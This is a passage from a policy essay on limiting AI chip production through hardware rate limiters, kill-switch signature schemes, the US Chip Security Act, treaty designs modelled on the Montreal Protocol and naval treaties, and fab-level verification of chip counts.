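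Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the major data centre construction planned for this decade. Built-in hardware will almost certainly miss that date. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years after manufacturers began active work, and Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches. Retrofits and firmware could come sooner. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described those working on slowdown technology as a small group of engineers.

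Political interest has grown faster than the engineering. Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that President Trump had hinted at such technology, saying that we "always have something to stop them", but his remark is not evidence that a working limiter exists.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold millions of chips with a rate limiter. In early 2021, gamers couldn't find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could earn at the time by having their computers perform calculations. Nvidia released a gaming card that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. It soon put the limiter on other cards and sold separate products to miners.

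Users got around part of the limiter in 2021 and all of it by 2022. They owned the cards, could experiment on them at home and stood to earn more money if they succeeded. An AI company under a production cap would have similar reasons to try and far more resources, and a government would have even more resources.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to newer designs. Nvidia's limiter was meant to discourage miners rather than withstand an intelligence agency. It also had to detect one kind of calculation and leave games alone, whereas a clock limit slows everything, whatever the chip is doing. And miners were scattered across the world, while most AI chips sit in large data centres that inspectors could visit. Still, this is the only time anyone has tried a limiter on so many high-performance chips, and it suggests that governments should let skilled attackers test a design for a long time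 before relying on it.

### How long new chips would take to cover the stock

Fitting limiters only to new chips would leave existing chips unrestricted. The stock of AI chips is expected to be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If every chip made after that had a limiter, manufacturers would have to produce 450 million H100-equivalents, nine times the existing stock, before chips with limiters made up 90% of total capacity.

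The time this takes depends on chip production, which is expected to be about 33 million in 2026. If production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers will make about 83 million in 2027 and 206 million in 2028, and the total made since the start of 2026 will reach 450 million early in 2029. The table gives the time for other growth rates. The last column assumes that a tenth of all working chips, old and new, retire each year.

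| Production after 2026 | Years to cover 90% if no chips retire | Years to cover 90% if a tenth retire each year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Doubles each year | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Frozen at 33 million a year | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Cut to half that level | 27 | 12.5 |
| Halted | Never | Never |

A production cap and a limiter on new chips therefore work against each other, because a tighter cap means old chips make up a large share of the stock for longer. Chips might go out of use sooner than the table assumes. If every chip failed at exactly six years old, the limiter would reach 90% coverage in about five and a half years under a freeze. But owners would try to keep old chips running under a cap, especially if those chips had no limiter.

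Rapid coverage also has a drawback, because by the time the limiter covered 90% of chips under 2.5-fold growth, the world would have ten times as much computing power as before. Switching off every chip with a limiter would only return the world to its original 50 million H100-equivalents, which is ample for frontier training runs. Anyone who defeated the limiter would also have the other 450 million.

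These figures also assume that the limiter is ready now. If adding it to all leading designs took one to four years, and production grew 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, 90% coverage would come about 3.4 to 6.4 years from the start of work. With a four-year delay, the number of H100-equivalents without a limiter would reach about two billion. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for when chips without flexHEG would no longer be useful for frontier development. They add the design time to the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a new generation of chips takes to displace an old one.

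Governments could shorten the wait by requiring firmware updates or retrofits on existing chips, or by buying them up. They could also fit limiters first and cap production later. But if they need to act within a year, a limiter on new chips can't be their main tool.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin's essay *d/acc* (2025) proposes a limiter for emergencies. Buterin would first try to control AI risk through legal liability for the harm AI causes. If that proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

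Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies couldn't keep one company's hardware running without doing the same for everyone else. Buterin suggests the system could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

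Buterin argues that this would make it hard to exempt militaries. Governments tend to excuse their militaries from safety rules, and Buterin considers them the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence. Developers would lose little until a pause began. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them. The target is 90–99% rather than 100% because getting the last few per cent would mean putting kill switches in laptops or coercing small countries.

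By Greenblatt's equation from earlier, a limiter that cut research compute by 90% would immediately slow algorithmic progress to about 35% of its normal speed, and a 99% cut would slow it to about 13%. However, a 99% cut would require the limiter to cover 99% of the chip stock. If manufacturers fitted it only to new chips and production grew 2.5-fold a year, reaching that share would take almost five years.

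Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop the world's AI chips by withholding its own. That makes a pause easy to start, but it also makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each body independently failed to sign on time in one week out of a thousand. The world's AI chips would stop by mistake about once every six years. If two signatures out of three were enough, the same failures would cause a stop only about once in 6,000 years, but two bodies would have to agree before a pause could begin. A grace period of a few days would prevent many accidental stops, but it would also delay deliberate pauses.

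Using one signature for every device also removes the random number that protects an individual licence. An owner might save the weekly signatures from before a pause and give them to chips that had been switched off. To reject these old signatures, each chip would need a reliable clock that keeps time without outside power. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement.

The all-or-nothing rule prevents favouritism, but hospitals as well as laboratories would lose their AI services, and the bodies could not start with a mild slowdown. A modified signature could include a number, such as 70%, that set the maximum speed of every chip. This would still treat everyone equally and let governments try a partial slowdown before an almost complete shutdown.

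Buterin admits that the scheme has gaps and calls it a stopgap. AI that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years, and consumer hardware would have no limiter.

### Plan A's "continue" messages

Under Plan A, the United States and China would each be able to shut off the other's chips. Davidson writes in the Forethought post that nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. Nearly all Chinese data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would need messages from the United States. If either government detected a violation, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

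Buterin wants international bodies that can only stop everyone's chips at once. Plan A assumes neither government will trust such a body with its security, so it lets each one stop the other's chips separately. That makes the threat more precise, but a government could also use it as a weapon in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

The messages would have to be much more frequent than Buterin's weekly ones. The plan's estimates imply that an intelligence explosion in 2033 could take about two weeks, so a chip with a week's permission could keep working through half of it after China stopped sending messages. Hourly messages would solve this, but a broken cable or a cyberattack could then halt a country's AI within an hour.

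Davidson doubts that the threat would work even with good technology. China might take several days to detect an American violation, and by then the explosion could be over, or the United States could have copied its models and methods to a safe place. A government planning to break the agreement could also disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips beforehand. If there were a third major power, such as Europe, it would be unclear who should control whose switch. If China alone could stop European chips, the United States would have to rely on China to act, and China and Europe might cheat together.

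Davidson worries most that China would detect a violation and still do nothing. Fear of retaliation deters countries from nuclear attack, and under Plan A it could also deter China from shutting off American chips, because the United States would shut off Chinese chips in return. Both economies would suffer immediately, and China might not improve its chances in the race that followed.

Withholding messages is easier to reverse than a missile strike, because a government can start sending them again. China could stop sending messages to American chips for a day while it investigated, which would do far less harm than bombing a data centre. But the United States might respond by cutting off China's chips, and a short suspension might give a violator time to disable the limiters. Davidson suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems that could bomb data centres without human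 approval. A much milder rule would be enough for the messages alone. Each government could agree that they stop automatically when inspectors lose access to a data centre.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls a limiter's keys can decide which companies and countries may use AI. If the manufacturer holds them, its government can order it to stop renewing a customer's licences. This would help enforce export controls, but it also gives foreign customers a good reason not to buy the chips. An international body would be more neutral, but its members would have to agree on who runs it and who may call a pause. Dividing the key among several organisations prevents any one of them from granting a renewal alone, but they could still abuse the power to refuse one.

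Hackers could exploit the limiter as well. A thief with the private keys could issue licences during a pause and defeat the limit. Even without the keys, an attacker who blocked licence renewals could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. The right to update the limiter's software may be the most dangerous power, since a malicious update could turn the limiter into a tool for spying. FlexHEG would therefore accept an update only if a set number of named parties approved it.

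China raised these fears publicly in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors (hidden ways to spy on or control a device) in the H20 chip. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress for tracking chips and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely, but it published no technical proof. Nvidia denied the accusation. *The Chip Security Act*, an article defending the US bill of that name, later quoted the company's demand for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

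The complaint may also have served China's interest in promoting its own chips. But the concern is reasonable, because a foreign government that can stop a country's chips from working has power over that country even if it never does so. The concern would be just as reasonable if the limiter were public and part of a treaty.

Petrie and Aarne try to answer such fears by making the design public and letting outsiders check that the system works as described. Checking is harder than publishing, because each country would have to confirm that the millions of chips it received matched the design and that nobody had added a hidden circuit during manufacture. Building the limiter deep into the chip makes it harder to remove but also harder for outsiders to inspect. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in a separate block of the chip and making only that block's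 design public. Auditors could then study the limiter without seeing Nvidia's trade secrets, though they would know much less about the rest of the chip.

Some people object to any tracking of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that critics of Plan A compared its chip rules to a "global panopticon". The rules are meant to show the American and Chinese governments where all the AI chips are, so that neither has to take the other's word. Buterin would exempt consumer devices, which would remove much of the privacy risk. The exemption would do less to protect a small AI company, which could lose its whole business if an official refused a renewal.

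### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, though not rate limiters. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate would add the act to the annual defence bill.

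By 9 December 2026 the act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Support grew after senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about smuggling. Beijing had already denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

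The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and location checks over the internet as acceptable methods, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The department would also have to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

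In an internet location check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

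The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's technical staff told him they could meet the requirements. Foster cosponsored the bill, so he has an interest in the answer, and he got nothing in writing. However, Nvidia has announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

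The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the location features the bill requires could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, considers the bill too weak. It provides for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a smuggler with advance notice could move chips before the auditors arrive or bring them back for the day. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about surprise visits is familiar from nuclear inspections.

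The act says that nobody may read it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) Supporters quote this passage as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but it does not by itself prevent a manufacturer from adding a limiter, or Congress from requiring one in another law.

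Location checks could still bring a limiter closer. A chip that can answer the server securely already has a protected key and firmware that the owner can't easily change, and it regularly exchanges messages with an outside authority. An expiring licence needs all of these, plus a trusted counter and control over the chip's speed. But if the Commerce Department allows it, exporters may choose audits instead, and then the chips would need no new features. The act also covers only exported chips, and most AI chips stay in the United States.

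## Drafting an agreement with lessons from environmental treaties

A national law covers only a country's own companies and exports, so a worldwide limit on chips would need an international agreement. The best-tested model is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, were destroying the ozone layer. Governments capped CFC production and then lowered the caps, and within a decade output had fallen by more than 80%. Nearly every country has joined the protocol and none has withdrawn, as Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

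### Counting production and consumption

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits two quantities in each country. Production is the amount that companies make, minus what they destroy by approved methods and what they use up in making other chemicals. The other quantity is

consumption = production + imports − exports

Some of the chemicals damage the ozone layer more than others, so officials multiply the amount of each by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures its damage relative to CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes, and a tonne of halon 1301, a gas in fire extinguishers, counts as 10. An agreement on chips could similarly count them in H100-equivalents.

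Limiting both quantities restrains countries that make the product as well as countries that buy it. Suppose a country makes 20 million H100-equivalents, imports 1 million and exports 18 million. Its consumption is 3 million. Since 1993, members of the protocol have not been allowed to subtract exports to non-members. If 2 million of those exports went to a country outside the agreement, the exporter's consumption would rise to 5 million, which gives it a reason to sell only to members. A chip clause based on these definitions might read:

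> Each party shall keep its yearly production and consumption of AI chips, in H100-equivalents, within the limits in the schedule. A party may deduct working chips that it destroys in front of inspectors.

The deduction would let a company replace a million H100-equivalents of old chips with a million of new ones, leaving the stock the same size. It should not apply to broken chips, or companies would exchange scrap for permission to make new chips.

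*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete draft of an AI treaty so far. The draft mainly limits training and research, but it also allows for a cap on chip production. Even broken chips would count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so that nobody can report a chip as scrap and then use it in secret.

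The protocol also lets one country transfer part of its production limit to another, as long as the total stays the same. With the same rule in a chip agreement, TSMC could move production from Taiwan to Arizona without renegotiating the cap.

### The schedule and the baseline year

The original schedule froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. As the evidence of damage grew, governments tightened it twice. A 1990 revision, reprinted in a Marine Mammal Commission compendium of treaties, committed them to review the schedule in 1992, aiming to speed it up. The final version for richer countries, in UNEP's *Article 2A*, cut the limit to 25% in 1994 and zero in 1996.

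Governments chose a baseline year that had already ended, so companies could not raise their output to earn a larger quota. But a country could add an unfinished plant's output to its 1986 figure, within limits, if it had started or contracted for the plant before the signing and had provided for it in national law. The same exception for fabs would be very generous, since TSMC alone plans five more in Arizona.

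The CFC freeze began almost 22 months after governments signed the protocol. If chip production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase more than fivefold in that time. Governments had also spent the two years before the signing under the Vienna Convention, an agreement to cooperate and do research that required no cuts. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for this sequence, and that restrictions should already apply while the parties work out the details. Treaty law allows governments to apply an agreement provisionally before they ratify it:

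> The limits apply from the day of signature. The baseline is each party's output in 2026.

The table shows how a schedule like the original one for CFCs might work for chips, if it took effect at the start of 2027. The table assumes that a tenth of the stock retires each year and that production without a limit would grow 2.5-fold a year. Quantities are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Limit, compared with 2026 output | Permitted production | Stock at end of year | Stock without a limit |
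|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | none | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| 2027 | 100% | 33 | 78 | 128 |
| 2028 | 80% | 26 | 97 | 321 |
| 2029 | 50% | 17 | 103 | 805 |
| 2030 | 25% | 8 | 101 | 2,013 |

The stock doubles to about 100 million H100-equivalents before it levels off. Keeping it there would take the equivalent of 10 million new H100s a year, or roughly 30% of 2026 output. This resembles the cap Scher and colleagues have in mind, which would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

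Like a limit on chip production, the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFC production did not remove the existing stock. CFCs already in refrigerators and insulating foam kept leaking for decades after production stopped.

By the end of 2030, the stock of chips under the limits would be a twentieth of what it would otherwise have been. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, AI would be about 13 months behind. But freezing production at 33 million a year would put it almost 12 months behind, so the later cuts add less than two months. The baseline matters more, because if negotiators took a year longer and used 2027 output, a freeze would permit 83 million a year and the delay by the end of 2030 would shrink to about eight months. If negotiators have to concede something, they should give up the later cuts before accepting a later baseline.

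### Trade with countries that stay out

From 1990, members of the protocol could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them, so a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers. Members also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs.

Several AI proposals include the export half of this rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny large quantities of advanced chips to countries that don't accept international safeguards. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also reward members with technical help in managing their AI systems. Scher and colleagues would normally refuse sales of AI chips to non-members and approve sales between members. They are stricter about the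 machines that make chips, which even members could buy only with American and Chinese approval. A chip is useful for a few years, but a country that joined, built fabs and then left could make chips for much longer.

The protocol's restrictions on imports from non-members would be harder to copy than its restrictions on exports to them. A non-member could export no chips but still sell access to AI models it had trained on uncapped chips. The protocol's drafters faced a similar problem with products made using CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. Members considered banning imports of these products from non-members, but decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. Telling which chips a company had used to train a model would be at least as hard as telling whether a product had been made with CFCs.

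One exception in the protocol would be very useful. A non-member can trade like a member if it meets all the limits and reports its data. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, can't join most treaties because few governments recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan admits inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two ideas fit together:

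> No party shall sell AI chips, or machines for making them, to a non-party, or buy them from one. This ban does not apply to a non-party that keeps within the limits and admits inspectors.

### Exemptions and poorer countries

After the CFC limit reached zero, governments could still agree to allow production for essential uses, such as inhalers for people with asthma. They were more lenient with methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages ozone. In 2005, when the ban took effect in richer countries, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for growing crops such as strawberries and tomatoes.

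Chip exemptions would attract similar lobbying, and they would be easier to abuse. A chip that a hospital buys to analyse scans could also train a frontier model. The exemption should therefore come with restrictions on the hardware:

> The parties may jointly approve extra chips for health, safety and basic research. These chips must stay in inspected data centres or have connection limits that prevent large training runs.

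The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time. A developing country could put off the limits for ten years as long as its consumption of CFCs stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. China and India both qualified. Richer countries also paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covers poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Governments wrote into the protocol that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving this money and technology.

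A ten-year delay would ruin a temporary chip agreement if it applied to China. At recent shares of the world's AI compute, the United States will have about 106 H100-equivalents per thousand people at the end of 2026 and China about 3.5. A threshold of one per thousand would leave China out, but it would let India build up about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, many times what a frontier training run needs. Poorer countries could get computing time instead of permission to buy chips:

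> Parties with less than one H100-equivalent per thousand people shall receive computing time in inspected data centres, paid for from a common fund.

### Expert review

Since 1990, panels of experts have had to assess the Montreal Protocol's limits at least every four years, using scientific, technical and economic evidence. If governments decide to tighten the limits on a listed chemical, the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country may accept or reject. But a country that rejects the amendment is treated as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

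Four years would be far too long for chips, because unrestricted output would grow 39-fold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body change some limits immediately if waiting created a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A less drastic version would be:

> A panel of experts shall report every six months. The parties may lower the limits or change how they convert chips into H100-equivalents. Either change requires a two-thirds vote that includes the United States and China.

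The second power would let the parties correct for gains in memory and connections, which H100-equivalents can miss.

### Why chips are harder to limit than CFCs

CFCs, like AI chips, came from a small number of companies. According to a quotation that a reader posted on Pielke's newsletter, former Dutch environment minister Pieter Winsemius said that only 38 companies in the world made CFCs and that "you can put them all in one room". DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, according to Dialogue Earth. TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking is far larger.

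The leading chemical firms, however, first opposed binding international rules and later supported them (Falkner 2005). Historians disagree about why. Jehn (2026) attributes the change to substitutes, which DuPont was in a good position to sell. DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. But Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) points out that in August 1986, when no good alternatives were ready, American producers endorsed mild controls, roughly a freeze on emissions, because of the scientific evidence.

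These accounts are compatible, because DuPont knew which chemicals might work but had little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheap. MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy* reports that DuPont spent $500 million on substitutes in the years that followed. The rules helped create the market for these substitutes, so negotiators don't have to wait until a substitute is finished.

The analogy fails for AI chips because substitutes would undermine a cap. A refrigerator that runs on another chemical still keeps food cold and does less damage to the ozone layer, so finding a substitute served the treaty's purpose. A better algorithm or an uncapped type of processor that did the work of capped chips would allow the AI progress the cap was meant to slow. Chipmakers therefore have no comparable substitute to sell, but a cap could still raise their prices and profits for a while, as it did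 for CFC makers. The United States taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover those profits, and a chip agreement could recover chipmakers' extra profits by auctioning permits, as Plan A would.

Even good substitutes can cause new problems. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) explains that governments added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol only in 2016, with the Kigali Amendment. Developers who are short of chips might similarly turn to methods that are efficient but harder to inspect.

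The ozone negotiators also had evidence of a measured harm. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, although firm proof that CFCs had caused it came only around the time the treaty was signed. By contrast, the worst harms people fear from AI are forecasts. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only after a crisis.

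Governments also gave up much less in 1987. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock market value and concludes that the AI industry is roughly 30 times larger. That comparison mixes a year's sales with the value of a whole company. Nvidia's sales in its last full financial year before the talk were about $130 billion, or 13 times the CFC figure. Advanced AI might also give countries a military advantage, which CFCs did not. Scher uses the protocol and older arms treaties to show that restricting a technology is possible, but doesn't claim that it will be easy.

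Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports export controls as one of several measures, along with compute thresholds for training. But it argues that better algorithms and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. The point about algorithms applies fully to a production cap, but the one about the grey market applies less, because smugglers can move chips between countries but can't add to the world's total.

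Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to support AI arms control and then cheat. They argue that American companies would mostly obey the rules because courts enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The biggest known violation of the Montreal Protocol, most of which happened in China, gives some evidence on this.

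### The CFC-11 violation

Every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs by 2010, apart from small exemptions. The amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling steadily, as expected, but in May 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Their measurements at remote sites implied that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. Leaks from old equipment could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

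The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% or more of the extra emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and increased its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions were back to about their level before the increase.

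The case partly supports Dodge and Hochberg, since Chinese companies broke the rules for years and the first proof came from abroad. But nobody has shown that the national government ordered the violations, and it acted once the evidence was public. It also had little to gain from cheap illegal foam. A government secretly building superintelligence would have much stronger reasons to hide the evidence.

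Secret chips would also be harder to find. The extra CFC-11 amounted to about 4% of the chemical's peak emissions in the late 1980s, and it went unnoticed for about five years. If a country secretly made 4% as many chips as the world did in 2026, it would get about 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year, over 40 times as many as a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs. Chips also release no distinctive gas that other countries can measure from a distance. A chip agreement would need independent evidence, such as fab inspections and records of memory sales, rather than relying on government reports.

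### Binding targets and leakage in the climate treaties

Climate treaties have had more trouble. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, but set none for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against an agreement of that kind, and the United States never ratified it. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

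Kyoto also allowed leakage, in which production moves to countries without a limit. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that binding targets had cut countries' domestic emissions by about 7% but had not reduced the emissions from making everything those countries consumed, because imports had made up the difference. Bornstein and Bedi explain that most leading emissions trading systems give permits away free to discourage companies from moving abroad.

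Leakage would be slower for chips at first, because a new fab takes years to build, but it could still be serious. China's Huawei will make somewhat under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if its output is close to 4% of Nvidia's. If China stayed outside the agreement and Huawei's output grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 13 million in 2029, while everyone else's combined output stayed frozen at 33 million. A shortage of foreign memory chips may prevent such growth, but only if the agreement's members keep withholding those chips. Trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's, which the Kyoto Protocol lacked, would be essential.

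The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted far more countries by letting each choose its own target, and the targets aren't legally binding. Finke counts 194 parties, but only 57 had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due. The United States has left twice. A chip agreement like this would be easy to sign and might at least make governments publish their production figures. But each government would probably pledge a limit close to what its companies already planned to make.

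### The Washington Naval Treaty

Naval competition after the First World War is a closer match for the military side. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships, although the prospects for arms control had seemed slight, according to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022). The agreement capped both total tonnage and the weight of each ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), battleships could weigh at most 35,000 tons, aircraft carriers 27,000 and cruisers 10,000, and the countries stopped building new battleships for ten years. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of large warships, including ships under construction.

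Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. They propose a training threshold of 10^24 operations, which some existing models exceed. Finke considers the treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had developed yet.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that limits can shift competition to whatever they leave out. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and navies soon raced to build cruisers at or near the 10,000-ton limit, some of them secretly heavier. Carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the total for carriers, so Japan planned a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryujo*. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that loophole and limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

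Nvidia did much the same with chips just below American export thresholds. A chip agreement could guard against this by capping total capacity and covering desktop cards as well as data centre chips:

> Every chip that can be used efficiently to train AI counts towards the total, whatever its maker calls it. The expert panel may add new types at any time.

The naval treaty also shows that unequal countries can agree to limits. In 1922 Japan accepted 60% of the tonnage allowed to each of the United States and Britain, and France and Italy accepted 35%. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that past arms control succeeded only between equals, which is too strong. But many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended in 1936.

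The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. That gap is much wider than the five-to-three ratio that Japan eventually rejected, so China would have even more reason than Japan did to object to limits that preserved the gap.

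## Verifying that the limit is kept

Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word for how many chips it had. Inspectors would have to find out how many chips the declared fabs make, where the existing chips are, whether anyone is running a secret fab, and whether rate limiters still work after the chips reach their owners.

What inspectors most need to check depends on the type of limit. For a production cap, they mainly need to count the chips made at known fabs and make sure there are no other fabs. For a rule on how companies use chips, they also need to find the chips already sold, which is harder. If the chips have rate limiters, inspectors also need to check that nobody has tampered with them.

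### Counting chips at the fab

New production is the easiest part to check because few companies make AI chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it much easier to track than chips that have already left the factory.

The bookkeeping could copy nuclear accounting, which checks that no uranium has gone missing. For each plant and each material, inspectors would calculate

missing amount = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − scrap − closing stock

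A fab could secretly divert processors even if inspectors counted every wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 processors the size of the one in Nvidia's H200, and some of those will not work. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month and reports that 70% of its processors work when the true figure is 80%. It could divert about 750,000 working processors a year without any discrepancy in its wafer records. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see the test results for each wafer and watch workers destroy the rejects.

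Inspectors can also count stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each H200 uses six. Suppose a packaging plant receives 1 million processors and 6 million stacks in a quarter, ships 900,000 finished chips and scraps another 40,000 along with their memory. It should have 60,000 processors and 360,000 stacks left. If inspectors find only 240,000 stacks, the missing 120,000 would be enough for 20,000 undeclared chips.

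Wafer counts and memory records are hard to falsify together when the processors come from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea, because companies in both places would have to agree on the same false figures. The check is weaker in China, where one government has power over Huawei, SMIC and the domestic memory makers. Memory records miss chips that rely on built-in SRAM instead of HBM, so inspectors would still need the wafer counts.

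At the packaging plant, inspectors could enter each finished chip in a registry with its serial number, speed and buyer. After delivery, they could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner had removed 1% of the 100,000 chips listed at a data centre, inspectors who checked 300 random serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1% were gone, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

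### Finding chips already sold

Plan A's registry would track chips after they leave the factory. According to Astral Codex Ten, buyers and data centres, like chip factories, would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The post compares this to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which add little to prices but lead to extra paperwork for doctors and patients, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. The United States already has part of such a system in its January 2026 chip rules, which require sellers to verify who their customers are and to show that those customers verify their own.

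A registry would need to list users as well as owners, because some leading developers mainly rent their computing power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes.

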